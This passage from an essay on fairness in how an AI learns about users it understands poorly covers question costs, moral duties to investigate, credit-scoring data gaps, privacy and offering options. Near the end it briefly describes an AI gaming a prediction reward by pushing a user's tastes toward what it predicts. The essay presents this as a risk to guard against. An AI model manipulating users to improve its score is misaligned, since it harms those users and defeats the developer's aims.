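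This works only if the AI recognizes how little it knows. An AI that relies on the stereotype that people like Ben hardly differ from one another thinks it knows him as well as it knows Ana, so it values another answer from either of them at 0.009. In the earlier example of such a stereotype, a second answer from Ben would lower his expected loss by about 0.13, even if the AI kept believing the stereotype. Such an AI can pass over the people it most needs to ask, so developers have to check its confidence against results before trusting it to choose its own questions.

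In a shared decision, such as setting the thermostat, learning more about Ben makes Ana slightly worse off, so an assistant that worked for her alone would have a reason not to ask him more. But a second answer from Ben still lowers their total expected loss by 0.08, so an AI that gives them equal weight should ask if the question is little enough trouble.

### Where efficient learning stops

Questions take time and money, so suppose each answer has a cost c, in the same units as the loss. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in a person's answers. To bring the expected error down to v, the AI needs n = s² × (1/v − 1) answers. The error plus the cost of the answers, v + c × n, is smallest when

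v = s × √c

If this value is above 1, the AI does best to ask nothing and use the population average. Otherwise, it should stop asking once the error has fallen to this level. The table shows where the AI would stop for Ana and for four versions of Ben.

| | s | c | Answers | Remaining error | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Ben, with equally clear and cheap answers | 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
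| Ben, with noisier answers | 3 | 0.01 | 21 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Ben, with costlier answers | 1 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Ben, with noisier and costlier answers | 3 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

When Ben's answers are noisier, the AI asks him more than twice as many questions as it asks Ana and still ends up with three times the error. When his answers cost more to get, perhaps because he needs an interpreter, it asks him fewer. If the AI uses the answers for 100 decisions instead of one, each person's remaining error falls to a tenth of what it was, but the ratios between people's errors stay the same.

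Weights matter here, although they make no difference to personal service when the AI has to act on what it already knows. If Ben's loss counts w times as much as the burden of the questions, the remaining error becomes s × √(c / w). For his error to fall to 0.1, his loss would have to count nine times as much when his answers are noisier, and 36 times as much when they are also more burdensome to get. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might accept a modest extra weight, but probably not one of 36.

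What fairness requires also depends on who bears the burden of extra questions. If the developer does, fairness can reasonably require it to spend more on Ben than efficiency alone would. But if the burden falls on Ben's own time and patience, extra questions can leave him worse off. Matching Ana's accuracy would take 81 of his noisier answers, and his error plus the burden of answering would total 0.91, hardly better than the 1.00 he would face if the AI had asked him nothing.

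A better way to help Ben is to make him easier for the AI to understand. If the AI misreads how he talks, the developer can improve its model of his speech until his answers are as informative as Ana's. Under the efficient plan, the AI would then ask him nine questions instead of 21, and the error would be 0.1 instead of 0.3. So where fairness requires more than efficiency does, the developer should usually provide a better model or an interpreter before the AI asks Ben more questions.

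### Whether anyone owes it to Ben to find out

So far, the reason to ask Ben has come from adding up losses. Many people think morality includes duties that don't reduce to such a sum, and philosophers disagree about whether some theories that include such duties can explain why anyone should gather information at all.

Holly Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, directs her argument at subjective deontological theories, which hold that a person's duties depend on what she believes about her options. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, quotes her main example. Claire, a human resources manager, must lay off either Max or Mina. Justice favours laying off the less productive one, but Claire has no idea which one that is. If she can't tell, the second-best rule is to lay off the most recent hire, Max. She could,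 however, investigate and find out who is less productive.

Smith accepts that people often should put off a decision until they know more, but she finds it hard to see how these theories could imply this. They could include a general duty to seek information, but such duties tend to be bad or vague advice. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) gives as examples a duty to question all one's beliefs, which seems to be poor advice, and a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree, which is too vague to help.

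Or they could derive the duty to investigate from the duties Claire will have afterwards. But on a subjective theory, her later duty depends on whether she investigates. If she does, she must lay off the less productive employee, and if she doesn't, she must lay off Max. She will do her duty either way. Smith argues that there is no merit in creating a weightier duty just to fulfil it. Suppose Devon can promise to look after one friend's cat or another friend's goldfish, and both friends could easily find someone else. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives him no reason to choose the cat. If Claire's case is similar, her later duties give her no reason to investigate, and the theory can't require her to.

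Swenson replies that laying off Max by default is regrettable in a way that feeding the goldfish instead of the cat is not. It is like the case of an employer who can't afford a living wage and pays as close to one as she can. The employer does nothing wrong, but her situation is regrettable because she falls short of an ideal of justice. Claire should investigate because doing so brings her closer to the ideal.

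Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, a draft of the article he published as *The Problem of Ignorance* (2020), thinks Claire's degrees of belief provide the solution. She may not believe that Max is less productive, or that Mina is, but she can be about 50% confident of each. Suppose laying off the right person scores 0 and laying off the wrong one scores −1. Her expected score is about −0.5 if she acts now, and about −0.01 if she first does an investigation that is 99% accurate. She must therefore investigate, even though she has no settled belief about how things will turn out. Lee-Stronach objects that Swenson never defines what it means to come closer to an ideal, and that Swenson's account gives no guidance when an investigation might be wrong.

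On the narrow question, Lee-Stronach seems to be right. Smith's puzzle depends on Claire having no probabilities for what she doesn't know, whereas an AI that knows little about Ben still has a probability for everything he might want. But Lee-Stronach's calculation doesn't settle whether the duty to investigate is owed to anyone. Max will certainly lose his job if Claire doesn't investigate and has about an even chance of keeping it if she does, so he could plausibly say that she owes it to him to find out. Mina is safe only as long as Claire stays ignorant, but she could hardly say that Claire owes it to her not to investigate.

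If Smith is right, these theories give Ben no claim to be asked, and an AI that follows one of them could treat him as an average person without neglecting any duty. On Swenson's view, Ben has a claim whenever serving him in ignorance would be regrettable. This captures the complaint well but doesn't settle how many questions the AI owes him. Lee-Stronach's method does give a number once someone has specified how bad each outcome is. If the aim is to serve Ben well, a second answer from him is worth 0.167 however well the AI knows Ana. Anyone who thinks the AI must also serve Ben as well as it serves Ana has to count unequal service as bad in itself, which the method allows but doesn't require.

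How much the duty demands also depends on who has it. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, argues that we should expect less of people when reliable information is harder to get. This would again leave people like Ben less well understood, since the AI's information about them is poor. But she is writing about ordinary citizens, such as a shopper who can't tell which report about a factory to trust. She describes Vanderheiden's proposal that states and firms should have heavier duties because they are more able to find things out. She also describes Bradford's proposal that the effort we owe should rise with the harm our ignorance could do. A developer is a firm, and it largely decides which languages the AI asks its questions in, so it can't fairly treat the difficulty of understanding Ben as a fixed fact that gives it a reason to do less.

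### Affirmative information

Lenders face a version of this problem. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked US credit records for 50 million people to data on mortgages, incomes and demographics. A widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants, by a standard measure of predictive power. Training a separate model for each group, or giving some groups more weight in training, barely reduced the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans or shorter histories, explained about half of it.

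They also estimate that making the scores equally precise would cut the disparities in mortgage approvals by up to half, though this figure is less certain than the measured gap because it comes from a model of how lenders decide. The shortage of data can also sustain itself. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Similarly, Ben may give up on an AI that serves him badly before it has learned anything from him.

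The economist Claire Lazar Reich (2021), in *The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes collecting more data about disadvantaged groups, which she calls *affirmative information*. Suppose a lender serves two groups, and a smaller share of group L than of group H is creditworthy. Reich proves that the lender will reject creditworthy members of L more often than creditworthy members of H if two conditions hold:

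- L's share of the people accepted is no larger than its share of the people who are creditworthy.
- The lender's acceptances are right less often for L than for H, or its rejections are right no more often for L than for H.

The reason is easiest to see in a formula for the share of a group's creditworthy members who get loans:

share accepted = accuracy of acceptances × (acceptance rate / creditworthy rate)

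Suppose two groups, H and L, each have 100 members, and 60 people in H and 40 in L are creditworthy. The lender accepts 60 people from H and 40 from L, which looks proportionate. If 80% of the people it accepts from H are creditworthy but only 70% of those it accepts from L are, then 80% of the creditworthy people in H get loans, compared with 70% in L. The lender can remove the gap by accepting more people from L or by predicting more accurately for L. Reich proves that every remedy takes one of these two forms as long as the predictions are uncertain.

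The problem can arise even when the lender knows as much about L as about H. In one version of Reich's model, predictions have a reliability of 0.5 for both groups, but average ability to repay is 0 in H and −1 in L. Shrinkage pulls each person's prediction toward their group's average, so people whose true ability is 1 receive an average prediction of 0.5 in H and 0 in L. This can happen even if the lender never sees which group anyone belongs to, since income and assets carry much of the same information. Raising the reliability for L to 0.75 would make the average predictions for these people equal, and raising it to 0.8 would bring the average in L to 0.6. Equal accuracy is therefore not always enough, and the AI may have to know members of a disadvantaged group *better* than it knows everyone else.

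Reich compared the two remedies using a US household survey. She counted people as creditworthy if they had paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014. Group H had studied beyond high school and group L had not. The basic model used only assets, debt and income. Under the remedy she calls affirmative action, the lender set a separate cutoff for each group so that creditworthy people in both had the same chance of a loan. Under the other remedy, the lender used many more facts about L and kept the basic model for H.

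Separate cutoffs narrowed the gap between the two groups by helping creditworthy people in L and hurting those in H. Richer data helped L more in most settings and left H almost unchanged. It also raised the lender's profit in every setting, because more people repaid their loans and about the same number defaulted.

This result is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates the case for affirmative information. The profits leave out the cost of collecting the data. The survey had already asked the questions, so the comparison doesn't account for applicants who would refuse to answer. As Reich notes, the richer data may also help less when the lender accepts nearly everyone. A lender could use both remedies, with separate cutoffs until it has better data.

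### When more data helps and when it doesn't

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argue that developers should consider collecting data before they restrict a model to make it fairer. They divide a model's error for each group into three parts, each with its own remedy. *Variance* is error from training on a limited sample, and more examples reduce it. *Bias*, in this sense, is error from using a type of model that fits the group badly, and a more flexible type reduces it. *Noise* is error that no model could avoid with the facts it is given, and only new kinds of facts reduce it. If noise differs between two groups, no model can be equally accurate for both without new kinds of facts, unless the developer deliberately adds variance or bias.

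In a test on predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the gap between men and women in how often the model missed high earners by 40%. But the researchers estimate that some gap would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women who were high earners and only 16% of the men. The researchers suggest that the recorded facts may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, in which case collecting more detail about these jobs would help more than adding more people to the data. In a smaller study of book reviews, by contrast, they found that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

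Later work by Chen, who led the 2018 study, is less optimistic about data from other sources. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), Tan, Shen and Chen trained models on intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They took 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding data from any other source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Increasing a group's share of the data did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing hospitals whose patients resembled the ones the model would serve. Collecting data and then recalibrating the model worked better than either step alone.

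These failures show the risk of gathering data on "people like Ben". Those people may differ from Ben, just as patients from another hospital may differ from the ones a model is meant to serve. Asking Ben gives the AI information about Ben himself, so it is usually safer than buying records of people who share his age or language, although the AI may need those records to understand his answers.

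The order in which developers collect data can matter too. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) tested a method for choosing whom to collect data from next when predicting where people will travel. It cut disparities between groups by 30% to 50% in the early stages. By the fourth batch of data, every collection strategy had reached the same overall accuracy, so the early gain in fairness came with almost no long-run loss of accuracy. Early gains matter if badly served users leave before the later batches arrive. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered a single county and inferred which groups people belonged to.

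### What it costs to be known

Reich's richer data included whether people had enough to eat, who lived in their household, and whether they took part in social programmes. A lender that followed her example exactly would ask only less-educated applicants about these things. These applicants might get more loans as a group, but each would have to give up privacy that wealthier or better-educated people keep. Some would also be denied a loan that a less informed lender would have given them.

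Lee-Stronach considers a case in which Claire can find out who is less productive only by violating Max's and Mina's privacy. Investigating may then bring her closer to one ideal of justice while making the decision worse overall. On his scale, where laying off the wrong person scores −1, investigating adds about 0.49, so it is worth doing only if the intrusion is less than about half as bad as laying off the wrong person. Someone who thinks a right to privacy shouldn't be weighed against such gains can also use his approach, because he allows for versions of decision theory in which some considerations always come first.

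The danger is greatest for people whom public agencies already watch closely. An AI may know very little about what a welfare claimant wants, even though government files on that person are extensive. Those files may be cheap to obtain, and a developer that considers only its own costs will collect too many. Suppose each record costs the developer 0.0001, causes Ben a privacy loss of 0.04, and is as noisy as his noisier answers. Counting only its own cost, the developer would collect 291 records and reduce its error about him to 0.03. If it also counted his privacy loss, it would stop at six. With 291 records, he would lose more than 11 in privacy, whereas his loss from an AI that knew nothing about him would be only 1. Privacy losses may not add up this neatly, but if c left them out, the duty to understand Ben would become a justification for surveillance.

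Collecting more data can also distort later data. Chen and colleagues warn of feedback loops, in which decisions based on a model change what its developers observe next. If an agency checks one neighbourhood more often, it will find more problems there, and an AI that learns from the results may recommend even more checks there.

Developers can sometimes choose questions that reveal less. *FairBED* (2026) describes a method for collecting data that reveals as much as possible about what a developer wants to predict and as little as possible about a fact the developer wants to protect, such as a person's ethnicity. A diet planner could ask which foods Ben avoids without asking about his religion. This works less well when the protected fact is closely tied to what the person needs. If Ben wants help with an addiction, almost any useful question will come close to revealing it.

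Another risk is that the AI might change Ben instead of learning about him. Its estimate of what he wants also becomes more accurate if his wants shift to match it. If a developer rewards the AI for predicting Ben accurately, the AI could succeed by repeatedly showing him popular films until he wants nothing else. This incentive is strongest with the people the AI knows least, because its predictions about them have the most room to improve. A developer can guard against this by asking people later whether they endorse how their tastes have changed, or by rewarding the AI for what it learns from neutral questions rather than for how predictable people become.

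### Whether the AI may serve someone worse for refusing

If Ben refuses a question that would be worth 0.167 to him, either the burden of answering outweighs that benefit or he doesn't know how large the benefit is. The AI can tell him the benefit, but it usually can't see the burden. If he still refuses once he knows the benefit, that is good evidence that the question isn't worth asking.

He may then get worse service than people who answer, at least where little is at stake. But the AI must still act on its best estimate, which keeps his expected loss at 0.5. Giving him anything less suitable, to punish him or to push him into answering, would penalise him for refusing. One test for a penalty is to compare his service with what the AI gives someone who never had the chance to answer. The two should be the same unless his refusal is evidence of what he needs.

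That exception is risky when people compete. Suppose four loan applicants have safety scores from 1 to 4, 4 being the safest, and each can prove their score by opening their bank records. A lender that knows nothing about them treats each as average, 2.5. The applicants at 3 and 4 gain by opening their records. The lender then knows that the other two average 1.5, so the applicant at 2 gains by opening theirs as well, and the last applicant's refusal reveals a score of 1. The freedom to refuse therefore protects nobody's privacy. To make it meaningful, an AI that allocates loans or places in a home-care scheme should not count a refusal against anyone. This makes its estimates somewhat less accurate, and some people with better claims will lose out. That seems justified for information as sensitive as bank or medical records, but less so for a fact that almost nobody minds sharing.

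### Serving people well without knowing more about them

Instead of questioning Ben or guessing, the AI can offer him several options and let him take the one he likes best, or make a choice that is easy to undo and let him correct it. The next table assumes that both people recognise which option suits them best. It also assumes that correcting a choice removes the mismatch completely but takes effort worth 0.25, so they do it only when the mismatch is worse than that.

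| | Expected loss, Ana / Ben |
|---|---|
| One choice, with no correction | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| A choice of two options | 0.04 / 0.18 |
| A choice of three options | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| One choice, which the person can correct | 0.08 / 0.16 |

With three well-spaced options, Ben does about as well as Ana when the AI chooses for her. Even two options help him more than a second answer would, which would only lower his expected loss to 0.33. The AI needn't keep a record of what he picks, so he can get most of the benefit of an AI that knows his interests without it having to know them. If the AI also offers Ana three options, it will still serve her better, but the gap will be about 0.08 instead of 0.4.

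The right to correct the AI also helps Ben far more than it helps Ana, but it gives him more to do. He would correct about 48% of the choices the AI makes for him, while she would correct about 11% of those it makes for her. The extra work hardly matters for a thermostat, but it would matter more if Ben had to keep correcting how the AI spells his name or what it assumes about his family. The developer should therefore make each correction easy and, if Ben agrees, let the AI remember it.

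These substitutes work best for decisions that people can judge and reverse. Ben can choose between three films, but probably not between three drugs, and he can't undo an operation. When a decision is dangerous and final, the AI should delay it if it can, or ask someone who knows him, such as his doctor. The AI can do more when mistakes are small. An infant can't choose from a menu, but the AI can suggest one new food at a time, and if the infant spits it out, the parents can go back to the old one at the next meal.
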